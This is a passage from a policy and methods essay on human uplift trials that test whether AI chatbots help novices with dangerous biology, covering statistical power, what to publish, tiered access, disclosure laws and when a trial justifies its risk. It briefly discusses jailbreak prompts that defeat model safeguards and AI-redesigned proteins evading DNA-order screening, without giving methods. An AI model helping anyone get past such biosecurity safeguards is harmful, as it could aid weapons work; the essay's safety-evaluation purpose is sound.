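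Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis of all five tasks is a good reply because it uses much of the detail that Romero-Severson and colleagues want and still compares randomly assigned arms. Its statistical model also estimates each participant's general skill, so a talented person who passes all five tasks doesn't count as five independent successes. For the core sequence, pooling narrowed the interval for the risk ratio from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35 without new participants, though the two intervals aren't strictly equivalent.

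Hong and colleagues chose this analysis late, but the next team could register it as the main analysis before starting. Researchers could also pool several trials, and *Principles and Guidelines* asks them to report results in a form that allows this. Four trials with 88 people per arm would together have about the 347 per arm needed to detect a doubling. But at two trials a year, that would take about two years, and the result would be an average over several generations of models.

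*Principles and Guidelines* keeps significance tests but recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, 0.005 instead of 0.05, partly because early mistakes could set bad precedents for the field. It also asks researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", and to collect interviews and chat logs that help explain the numbers. The stricter threshold would require many more participants. OpenAI's concern favors a less strict threshold, because a test meant to warn of danger may do more harm by missing a real effect than by raising a false alarm.

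The table shows how many people each arm would need for 90% power in a one-sided test, depending on how often the researchers will tolerate a false alarm when AI doesn't help.

| Success rates, control arm and AI arm | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18.8% and 40.4% (Active Site's plan) | 39 | 73 | 126 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% (a doubling) | 183 | 347 | 602 |
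| 6.6% and 21.6% (a 15-point rise) | 47 | 88 | 153 |

These positions are compatible if scientific claims require stronger evidence than company precautions. A scientific claim that AI helps novices make viruses should meet a strict standard, but a company can sensibly strengthen a safety classifier on much weaker evidence, since it can relax the classifier later if the alarm was false. Blocking legitimate biologists for months also harms their work, so even a precaution needs some threshold of evidence. The company should commit to that threshold before the trial starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that suits its product.

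## What can be published, and who decides?

Researchers can publish only part of an uplift trial. For example, they can announce the overall result, keep the transcripts private and show the scoring guide to a few approved readers. No general rule determines who makes these choices. In most cases so far, the research team, its advisers, its funders and the AI developer have decided among themselves.

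### What each part of a report gives away

Most of the information hazard in a trial report comes from a few of its parts. The table shows what different readers could get from each.

| Part of the report | Regulators learn | Scientists learn | An attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall effect | Whether a model may need stronger safeguards | How the result compares with other trials | Whether AI helps people like the participants |
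| Task list | Which threat the result concerns | Whether the tasks resemble that threat | Which skills specialists think matter |
| Scoring guide | What counted as success | Whether the marks measure success | How to check his own work |
| Failure points | Which materials or services to control | Where AI helps and where it doesn't | Which skills to recruit |
| Best model | Which developer to contact | Which abilities make a model useful | Which model to use |
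| Successful prompts | Which safeguards failed | How skilled users get better answers | Wording to copy |
| Transcripts | Little that a good summary would leave out | Why the AI helped or misled people | Working answers to specific problems |

The overall effect is the easiest part to publish. Regulators can hardly act without it, and knowing that 30% of people passed with a chatbot and 20% without it doesn't help an attacker with any particular step. If the effect is very large, the team might reasonably wait a few weeks to publish while the developer tightens its safeguards. In the meantime, someone outside the company should know the result and when it will be published.

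The danger of publishing a task list or scoring guide depends on what the participants did. In a laboratory trial with harmless materials, the tasks come from ordinary biology courses, and the guide might only give the proportion of cells that must be alive. In a planning study, the tasks may concern real weapons, and publishing a guide that describes a perfect answer comes close to giving readers that answer.

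Publishing where participants failed helps governments as well as attackers, because a government that learns where most novices got stuck could restrict a service needed for that step. Researchers can reduce the hazard by grouping the steps into early, middle and late stages, which still lets readers see whether AI helped people finish or only helped them start.

An attacker can immediately use a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, while the public gains almost nothing from seeing it. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the company privately, give it a fixed period to make a fix, commonly 90 days, and then publish. The same approach works for a model on a company's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

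Scientists lose most when researchers withhold transcripts. A low success rate might mean that the model gave bad advice or that people misapplied good advice, and the transcripts are the best evidence of which it was. But they may contain correct answers to dangerous questions and enough personal detail to identify a participant. Instead of publishing the transcripts, researchers could have two people classify each exchange, then publish the totals and let outside scientists check a sample under supervision.

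Parts of a report that are safe to publish separately can be hazardous together. For example, an attacker can combine a table that ranks the models with one that shows where AI helped most. Reviewers should therefore read everything the team plans to release, including data files and code.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Active Site disclosed

| Part of the report | OpenAI | Anthropic's 2025 trial | Hong and colleagues |
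| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall effect | Average scores, with data files | Average marks and their ratio | Success counts, with analysis code |
| Task list | One example from five tasks | General description | All five tasks |
| Scoring guide | A few sample criteria | Not published | Pass marks for every task |
| Failure points | Scores for each stage | Little detail | Progress through 22 steps |
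| Models | Named | Named | Named, with each family's share of use |
| Transcripts | One partly hidden answer | Not published | General findings only |

OpenAI withheld its full task list and scoring guide because of information hazards. It showed only one of the unrestricted model's answers, partly redacted. But it published results for each stage of creating a threat, including two at which students with GPT-4 scored about as well as biologists without it. Those results could in principle direct an attacker's attention to those stages. The danger is probably slight, since the groups were small, the differences weren't statistically significant and the model is now old.

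Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported average marks of about 25% without AI and 63% with Claude Opus 4, but did not include the scoring guide. Paskov and colleagues cite the card as an example of results that omit key methodological details for safety reasons. Without the guide, outsiders can't tell whether participants with AI wrote better plans or just longer ones that earned more marks. This matters because Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards partly because of the trial, so it may have had more practical effect than either of the other two trials.

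Hong and colleagues could be much more open because their tasks were harmless. They published their analysis plan, the pass marks and the number of people who got past each step. Their data and code statements do not list any transcripts, though the paper describes in general terms what the transcripts showed. Harmless proxy tasks therefore allow other scientists to check the work, as well as protecting participants. A task closer to real weapons work might seem more convincing, but readers would have to take more of the result on trust.

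Some omissions have nothing to do with security. Active Site's summary for general readers reports that the average novice's success rate with AI is probably between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate without it. That range comes from the late pooled analysis. The registered analysis gave a much wider range, 0.24 to 2.62, which appears in the paper but not in the summary. Someone who read only the summary would think the trial was more precise than it was.

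### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous result without its details failed within four months. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered an H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the papers.

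In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The editors took it seriously, but they wanted the government to create a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details.

Nobody created a system for sharing the details only with selected scientists. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that the full papers should be published after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up such a system quickly. It was unclear who would hold the details or decide which scientists could see them, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws added difficulties.

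The board reversed itself on March 30, after reviewing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate dangerous misuse. The board also heard new evidence that the details could help health agencies recognize threatening viruses in nature. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

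The board's review also came late, after Fouchier had described his work at a scientific conference in September 2011 and after editors and peer reviewers had read the manuscripts. An uplift team can avoid this by deciding, before it recruits anyone, which parts of the report it will publish, who will see the rest, and what would justify changing the plan.

The case for withholding details is stronger for uplift trials than it was for the bird flu papers. A health agency looking for dangerous mutations needs to know which mutations they are, whereas a regulator deciding whether a chatbot needs a stronger safety classifier usually needs only the overall effect and a good description of the method. The developer may need the prompts and some transcripts, but it can get those privately.

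It would be harder to stop anyone from publishing an uplift trial. In 2011 the government needed to persuade two journals. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the computational biologist Anthony Gitter pointed out that some developers of AI tools for biology skip journals and post results on their own websites. OpenAI published its trial on its website, Anthropic reported its trial in a system card, and Hong and colleagues released a preprint (a paper that appears before journal review), so no journal editor had a chance to object before the results were public.

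### Who should see the restricted details?

*Tiered access* means publishing a general account while giving sensitive details only to approved readers. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended combining it with an advisory board of scientists and people from the relevant field. The board might include national security advisers for a bioterrorism study, or doctors for a medical study. It would judge the information hazards independently, and the researchers would then decide how much detail each audience should get.

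In the invented trial with glowing bacteria, everyone could read the overall effect, the tasks and the pass marks. If the team also collected successful jailbreaks, it would send them straight to the developer. Qualified researchers could apply to see transcripts with names removed. A government body that tests AI models could see everything.

A system roughly like the one the bird flu journals had asked for now exists. Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, found that proteins redesigned by AI could get past some of the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. *Science* published their paper in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, took charge of the restricted data and code and began reviewing requests to use them.

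James Diggans of Twist told the National Academies workshop that expert reviewers disagreed widely about what to restrict, depending on how much risk each was willing to accept. The most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, he said, because papers lose information until every reviewer is satisfied. He called for more formal norms about what counts as a serious information hazard.

If any member of a board can block publication, a larger board is more likely to withhold harmless details. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless detail. A board of five would withhold it 41% of the time, and a board of ten 65% of the time. Separate research teams have the opposite problem, because if five teams could each publish the same dangerous detail, the least worried team decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's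 curse* in 2016.

A majority vote would deal with the first problem but might overrule the only member who understood the danger. A better rule would let any member delay publication for a short time by explaining in writing how someone could use the detail to cause harm. The board would then vote on that explanation. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his company had asked reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and that they agreed fairly easily. (They were reviewing a different product, so the instruction may not be the reason.)

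Tiered access also costs money. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the National Academies workshop that academic researchers and small companies can't afford to build tiered-access systems and that government funders should help. Another risk is that approval goes mostly to people at famous institutions. Another participant suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

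A developer that controls access to the transcripts could limit criticism by approving friendly researchers and keeping others waiting. The custodian should therefore be independent of the developer and publish how many requests it refuses. It should also review each restriction after a year or two, because a list of a model's weaknesses may become harmless once the model is obsolete, although a correct answer about a weapon remains dangerous.

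### Checking what the public can't read

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a way to make a report more credible without publishing its hazardous parts. The developer omits the sensitive details, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the published report. Readers still can't check omitted details such as the scoring guide, but they know that someone outside the company has seen them.

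A third party that confirms only that it received the scoring guide gives readers little reassurance. A useful statement would cover whether the guide measures what the report claims, whether the withheld results agree with the published ones, and whether the reviewers asked for anything they didn't get. The third party also needs to be free to publish an unfavorable statement.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Reports that follow its checklist include an example question and answer, the exact model version, the grading method and the uncertainty in the results. They also include how long the developer had to interpret the results before releasing the model, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. Few companies would volunteer these last two details, which help readers judge whether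 the developer rushed its conclusions to meet a deadline.

The standard gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, for which the checklist would also need to cover how researchers assigned people to arms, what tools the control arm had, and how many participants dropped out. None of these facts would help an attacker much. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a plan. Companies can't easily justify omitting such details on security grounds.

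The standard also applies only to what a report contains. A company could meet every item on the checklist for one trial without disclosing that it had run others.

### The trials that don't appear

Some trials never become public. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. Nine of the studies had been published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. RAND released the findings in a 2026 working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which may not have been formally peer reviewed.

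Three out of 16 is probably an underestimate of how often trials stay private. Paskov and colleagues found people through published studies and then asked them to suggest others, which can easily miss work nobody talks about. They contacted 53 people, and 16 took part. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more. They think confidentiality explains this, rather than a lack of company trials.

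The interviews don't show what the three missing studies found. Not all 16 studies concerned dangerous abilities. Seven were about misuse, and others were about subjects such as medicine and software engineering. A company might keep a study private because publishing it would reveal a product plan, help an attacker, or embarrass the company. A company can have more than one of these reasons, and outsiders can't tell which apply.

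### Five null results and no positive ones

Suppose that ten AI models all give real uplift and that researchers run one trial of each, with 50% power. About five trials will find a statistically significant effect and about five won't. If only the non-significant results are published, readers will see about five trials, none of which found significant uplift. They could wrongly conclude that none of the ten models gives uplift, even if every published report is accurate.

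Readers who knew about all ten trials would reach the opposite conclusion. If none of the models helped and each trial had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that exactly five of the ten would find a significant effect is about 1 in 16,000. If all the models helped and each trial had 50% power, the chance is about 1 in 4. Knowing how many trials took place and how many found an effect is therefore almost as valuable as reading the reports.

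A reader could often detect the uplift by combining the five published reports if they gave their estimates and uncertainty, but not if they said only "no significant uplift." With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 50% power, the true effect is about 1.645 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The average estimate from trials that miss significance will be about 0.85 standard errors, roughly half the true effect. Combining five such trials of the same size shrinks the standard error by a factor of √5, so the average result becomes 0.85 × √5 = 1.9 standard errors, which passes the 1.645 threshold.

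Ordinary academic publishing tends to err in the other direction, because journals and authors prefer positive findings. If journals published only the five significant trials, readers would correctly conclude that AI helps, but the published effects would be about 50% too large on average.

Selective publication can badly distort the evidence, as it did for antidepressants. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published studies of these drugs with the records companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 studies the agency considered positive, 37 had been published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 had not been published and 11 had been published in a way that made them look positive. Researchers could discover this only because the regulator had a list of all the studies.

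Some positive results from uplift research are made public. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, publicized the large effect in the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, and Anthropic and Amazon have both reported trials that found uplift. But nobody can say what share of positive trials these represent, because there is no complete list of them.

A public register would help if it had the right rules. Hong and colleagues registered their trial on AsPredicted, a website that timestamps research plans, before participants started work. The site lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely, so readers can use it to confirm that a published trial followed its plan, but not to count the trials that were never published. A better register would immediately show that a trial existed, who paid for it, and when to expect a result, but could hide the model's name and the tasks until release. After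 the deadline, it would show either the overall effect or a reason for withholding it that an independent reviewer had checked.

Registration should cover the stopping rule too. Otherwise a company could check the results halfway through, abandon a trial that was going badly, and describe it as an unfinished pilot.

### Who gains from a particular result?

An AI developer can lose money if a trial finds that its model helps people do something dangerous, because it might have to delay a release or add a filter that annoys legitimate customers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies funded flawed research, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. These cases show why nobody should rely solely on a seller's account of its own product, but they are not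 evidence that any AI company has hidden an uplift trial.

Conflicts of interest can favor alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A model that makes novices much better at biology may impress a developer's customers, and a company that has already built expensive safeguards might benefit from rules that force its competitors to do the same. Funders who want more action on biological weapons may find a large effect easier to use than a null result.

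Independent researchers have a less obvious conflict of interest. A team that relied on a developer's cooperation this year may need it again next year, and may soften a conclusion without being threatened. Paskov and colleagues report one practitioner's comment that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but note that researchers who depend heavily on a developer may have little leverage to insist on one.

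A fair contract would give the developer a short period, perhaps 30 days, to identify security hazards and factual errors. It would not let the developer delay a result because it was embarrassing. If the researchers and the developer disagreed about a hazard, an independent reviewer would decide, and the researchers would disclose the disagreement in the final paper. Both sides should agree to these terms before the trial starts, when neither knows whom the result will favor.

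Better disclosure of interests would also help. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests and name their funders separately, as scientific papers commonly do, so someone who read only the declaration would miss the industry funding and the funders' seats on the advisory board. A single statement should list who paid for the study, who supplied the models, who saw the results early and who could have stopped publication.

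The field is small, so there are further overlaps. Hong also co-wrote the RAND interview study, and Righetti is the corresponding author of *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They know the practical problems better than almost anyone, but researchers who run trials shouldn't be the only people deciding what trial reports must contain.

Predictions made before the results are known offer some protection against self-serving interpretation. Righetti argues in a piece for METR that policymakers need transparent methods to interpret a trial, and that the forecasts collected for his own trial were a very useful reference point. Parry and colleagues published what forecasters and specialists had expected, so the research team could not later claim that everyone had foreseen such low success rates. A developer could go further and publish how it would respond to each possible result.

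### What the law makes companies disclose

Laws in California and New York require some public reporting of safety evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues note, but neither state requires a company to publish a complete uplift trial.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, so the summary would have to cover a trial that was part of such an assessment.

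Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but the company makes the first decision about what to remove, and no independent reviewer has to approve it.

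The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to selective publication. If a company ran two trials of the same model, found large uplift in one, and cited only the other as evidence of safety, the state's attorney general might argue that it had misled the public. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and the attorney general would first have to learn about the missing trial.

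New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to largely follow California's law, with similar public summaries and room for redactions. The earlier requirement would have been useful for uplift trials because an investigator could have used the records to check a disputed result, even though they were not meant for general publication.

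Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the regulator receives much more information than the public. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also agree to publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

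Random sampling is a good idea because it prevents a company from choosing the five conversations that make its model look best. Five is very few for an eight-week trial with thousands of conversations, though the AI Office can ask for more.

The timing of a trial may determine whether anyone outside the company hears about it. California requires a public summary when a model is released, so a company that finished a trial three months later might not have to publish anything about it until its next release. Under the European code, a company must update its report to the AI Office if new evidence seriously undermines its earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable. A trial that found unexpectedly large uplift would probably require an update, but the public might still see only a short summary.

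All these duties fall on developers. The laws don't require a nonprofit that runs its own trial, as Active Site did, to publish anything, even if it finds that a model already on sale substantially helps novices.

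## When is a trial worth its risk?

Even with good supervision and a careful publication plan, a trial is worth its risk only if some decision depends on the result and no safer test could settle that decision. This rules out many trials, partly because developers often strengthen their safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous.

### False alarms and false comfort

A trial can correct a false alarm. In a 2023 classroom exercise, Emily Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make the necessary agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) that the exercise did not compare chatbots with the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots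 added.

A trial can also correct a false sense of safety. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, the model's instruction reached expert level about as often for radiological plans (68%) as for chemical ones (69%), but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon couldn't have determined from the ratings alone which of the two needed urgent attention.

Badly designed trials can also give false reassurance. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence available by early 2025 and concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk. They relied partly on non-significant results from RAND and OpenAI studies that were too small to rule out a moderate effect. They argued more convincingly that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The Active Site trial later gave that argument some support.

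The case against trials is that they may teach participants hazardous skills, produce findings useful to an attacker, or delay safeguards. Active Site's paper appeared almost eight months after the trial's first laboratory session. A company that waited for such a result before adding safeguards would leave the public unprotected in the meantime, and it could prolong the delay by asking for another trial if it disliked the result.

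### How much risk does a trial add?

The *added risk* of a trial is the risk if it goes ahead minus the risk if it doesn't. Peppin and colleagues use "marginal risk" similarly for AI models, comparing the danger a model creates with the danger from tools people already have.

Giving trial participants access to a public model adds little risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that control participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, which is a problem for measurement but also shows that participants don't depend on the trial for access. Most of the added risk comes from laboratory practice, training in how to use the model, and the published report.

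If one adult in 100,000 would misuse what they learned, as in the earlier example about vetting, a public chatbot with 50 million adult users would already reach about 500 such people. The expected number in an AI arm of 75 randomly chosen adults would be 0.00075, and everyone in that arm could have used the chatbot anyway.

A model with its protections removed adds more risk because participants can get answers that the public version would refuse to give. An unreleased model gives them abilities that nobody outside the company has yet, but if the company is about to release the same model with the same protections, early access adds risk for only a few weeks. The risk is greatest when an unreleased model has its protections removed, especially if the company later decides it is too dangerous to release.

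The trials that add the least risk are often the least useful. Testing a model that anyone can download gives participants almost no new access, but the developer can't recall the model if the trial shows it is dangerous. The result could still influence the next release, or persuade DNA suppliers to screen their orders more carefully. A trial before release adds more risk, but the developer can still change the model or keep it private.

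### Would the result change a decision?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model gives novices serious uplift. It is considering a trial that would give a positive result 70% of the time if the uplift were serious (70% *sensitivity*) and a null result 95% of the time if it were not (95% *specificity*).

If there were 1,000 models like this one, 200 would give serious uplift, and the trial would detect 140 of them and miss 60. Of the other 800, it would correctly clear 760 and wrongly flag 40. A positive result therefore means a 78% chance of serious uplift (140 ÷ 180), and a null result means a 7% chance (60 ÷ 820).

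The trial matters only if the developer would act differently at 7% than at 78%. The table shows what a developer would do about a new safeguard, depending on how sure it needs to be of the danger.

| Chance of serious uplift needed to justify the safeguard | No trial (20%) | Null result (7%) | Positive result (78%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Add it | Add it | Add it |
| 10% | Add it | Leave it out | Add it |
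| 50% | Leave it out | Leave it out | Add it |
| 90% | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |

In the first and last rows, the trial would expose people to risk without affecting the decision, so the developer should cancel it.

How likely serious uplift must be to justify a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose serious uplift would cause an average of $100 million in harm a year, and a safeguard would prevent all of it but cost $10 million a year, mostly by blocking legitimate work. The safeguard is then worth its cost if the chance of serious uplift is at least 10%.

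Without a trial, this developer would add the safeguard and pay $10 million. With a trial, it would pay for the safeguard only after a positive result, which happens 18% of the time, so the safeguard would cost $1.8 million on average. The developer would also leave the safeguard out in the 6% of cases where the trial missed serious uplift, which adds $6 million to the average cost. The total is $7.8 million, so the trial saves $2.2 million over the year. If the trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, only $0.3 million would remain to justify the added risk.

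A weaker trial could be worthless for this decision. Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With that sensitivity, a null result would lower the chance of serious uplift only from 20% to 14%, so the developer would keep the safeguard whatever the trial found.

The 70% sensitivity figure depends on how well the proxy task captures the danger as well as on statistical power. A trial with 90% power would have roughly that sensitivity if its proxy task captured the danger in 78% of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. That is sensible, but the smallest effect in their example is a fivefold improvement in performance. A trial designed to detect an effect that large could easily miss a model that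 doubled novices' success rate.

Nobody knows the harm from serious uplift well enough to calculate an exact threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that risk estimates would ideally determine when a developer adds safeguards, but aren't yet reliable enough. It suggests using the estimates to help set capability thresholds, which a developer can test more directly. A rough estimate may still be enough to decide whether to run a trial. In the example, the developer only needs to know whether its threshold lies between 7% and 78%.

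A null result is also weak evidence about the most a model could do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds on what AI systems can do. If 30% of the AI arm succeeds, people like the participants can do at least that well with the model, and more practice or better prompts might raise the figure.

### Does equipoise apply?

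Medical researchers often justify random assignment by *equipoise*, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Without it, they would knowingly give some patients worse care. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty must exist among experts as a group, so a doctor who prefers one treatment may still enroll patients if other experts reasonably disagree.

The concern about withholding a beneficial treatment from the control arm hardly applies to most uplift trials, because novices lose nothing they need when researchers block their access to chatbots. The treatment given to the AI arm, however, might endanger other people, and better results in that arm suggest a greater danger to the public.

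Uncertainty about what a model can do isn't enough to justify an uplift trial. Nobody knows exactly how far an unrestricted model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, but it would be indefensible to find out by letting novices try. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that ethical reasons can rule out such a direct test.

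A trial can be worth its risk even when experts are confident about the direction of the effect. Most forecasters expected AI to help in the Active Site trial, which might have counted against running it under a strict reading of equipoise. But the trial was valuable because the result was so far from what they expected.

A trial is easier to justify when well-informed people disagree about what the developer should do and the result would bring them closer to agreement. If they all agree that the model needs a stronger safety classifier, the developer should strengthen it without running a trial. They may still disagree about whether to release a downloadable version, and that disagreement could justify a trial.

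Equipoise applies better to trials of emotional dependence because the participants themselves may suffer. If researchers already had good evidence that one chatbot caused compulsive use, assigning people to it for a month would be hard to defend, however useful the measurements might be.

### When suspicion is strong

A trial is more dangerous when the model has a large effect, because participants in the AI arm learn more and the report is more useful to an attacker. But the people who most want a trial are often those who expect a large effect, which suggests that the most useful trials will also be the least acceptable.

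The conflict exists only up to a point. The next table uses the same trial and costs as before and changes only the developer's initial suspicion.

| Initial chance of serious uplift | After a null result | After a positive result | Average saving from the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.6% | 22% | $0.8 million |
| 10% | 3% | 61% | $5.9 million |
| 20% | 7% | 78% | $2.2 million |
| 30% | 12% | 86% | Nothing |

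The trial is most useful when the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, where the developer has equally strong reasons to add the safeguard and to leave it out. At 30%, the safeguard would be justified even after a null result, so the trial can't change the decision. The risk to outsiders keeps rising with the chance that the model is dangerous.

If suspicion is this strong, the developer should add the safeguard and skip the trial, at least for this decision. More expensive decisions have higher thresholds. If withholding the model altogether would cost $60 million a year, the developer would need at least a 60% chance of serious uplift to justify it. A trial could then change the decision, because a positive result could raise the developer's estimate from 30% to 86%.

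Researchers can also study a dangerous capability in stages. They could begin with written tasks on harmless subjects, then give a few people a short laboratory task, and run a large trial only if the earlier results left an important decision open. The early stages would miss some dangers, but they would avoid exposing 150 people to a model when a test with ten people could have shown that it was useless or alarming.

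### Stopping an uplift trial early

A medical trial may end early because one treatment is clearly better and everyone should have it. An uplift trial might instead end early because, once researchers know that the AI helps a great deal, further sessions would teach participants more but add little to what the researchers know.

Hong and colleagues do not report comparing the two arms partway through the trial. Someone outside the main team would have had to do this, because the investigators and most of the staff did not know who had access to AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms, and someone in that role could have monitored the results. But all 153 participants joined in a single batch, so stopping early would only have shortened their training.

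Recruiting in batches would make a stopping rule more useful. Suppose that in the first batch, two of 40 people in the control arm and ten of 40 in the AI arm succeed. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the AI arm would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Under a common rule for medical trials with a single halfway check, researchers would stop only if that probability were below about 0.9%, so they would recruit the second batch.

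A developer can act on weaker evidence than that, so an independent monitor could warn the developer about the first batch and let the trial continue. The developer could then tighten the public version and leave the trial's version unchanged.

Researchers may also be justified in stopping a trial that is unlikely to answer its question. If almost everyone in both arms is failing halfway through, the researchers could cancel the next batch of participants or give them an easier task. If they stop the trial for this reason, they would have to report the result as inconclusive, since it doesn't show that the AI is harmless.

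A single success in the AI arm is, by itself, weak evidence of danger. If exactly one person succeeds in a trial with equal arms and AI makes no difference, that person will be in the AI arm half the time. Yet under Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal, performance above zero with AI and zero without it gives an infinite uplift ratio, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. The success should prompt someone to read the transcript and find out what the AI contributed.

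### Trials with experts and teams

Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people from their study, arguing that experts could already plan an attack without AI and that including them would inflate the measured effect. They also say that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model creates new attackers, not on whether it helps people who are already dangerous.

The first argument is weak. If researchers randomly assign experts, both arms have the same skills on average, so those skills don't inflate the difference. They might shrink it, because someone who can already do the task has less room to improve. The second argument accurately describes many policies but doesn't show that they address the right question. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who needs help with one biological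 technique isn't a novice but still can't do everything the task requires.

The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass attack, in a country with 250 million adults, of whom 200,000 are trained biologists. The country would have about 250 potential attackers, but on average only 0.2 of them would be biologists. A biologist would have to be about 1,250 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger. That could be true if almost every novice would fail. Experts may also benefit from a new model sooner than novices, so expert trials could give an earlier warning.

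Trials of expert teams doing new research are harder to run than trials of novices, partly because success at new research is hard to define. In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti adds that expert teams are harder to recruit and that dual-use work requires more responsible oversight. Researchers could avoid some of the danger by choosing a harmless problem, such as making an industrial enzyme tolerate more heat, but they would then have to infer whether the same help from AI would matter for weapons.

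Experts also differ greatly in skill, so a small trial could easily put the best people in one arm. A *crossover trial* reduces this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that each person is compared with themselves. If the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks is 0.6, a crossover trial needs about a fifth as many people as an ordinary one. This figure assumes that nothing people learn on the first task helps with the second, which may be untrue for those who use the AI first.

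Testing teams raises the number of participants again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to match the unit they randomize to the way participants influence one another. Teammates share answers, so researchers should randomize whole teams and count each team as one unit. A trial that needs 73 success-or-failure results in each arm would need 73 teams in each, or 438 people if every team has three members. This is probably too many for a trial of skilled biologists, though researchers could use fewer teams if they scored progress instead of recording only success or failure.

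### Can a safer method answer the question?

Benchmarks are the obvious first choice because they train nobody. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

*U* ~ β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ

*U* is uplift, each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each β measures how much a change in that score changes the predicted uplift. Researchers would estimate the β values from trials of older models, then use a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would need human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crossed a set level.

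This is a good long-term plan, but too few comparable trials exist for it to work yet. Published studies differ in their tasks, participants and scoring, so researchers can't reliably estimate several β values from them. The prediction would also be least reliable for a model much more capable than any in the earlier trials, which is the kind people worry about.

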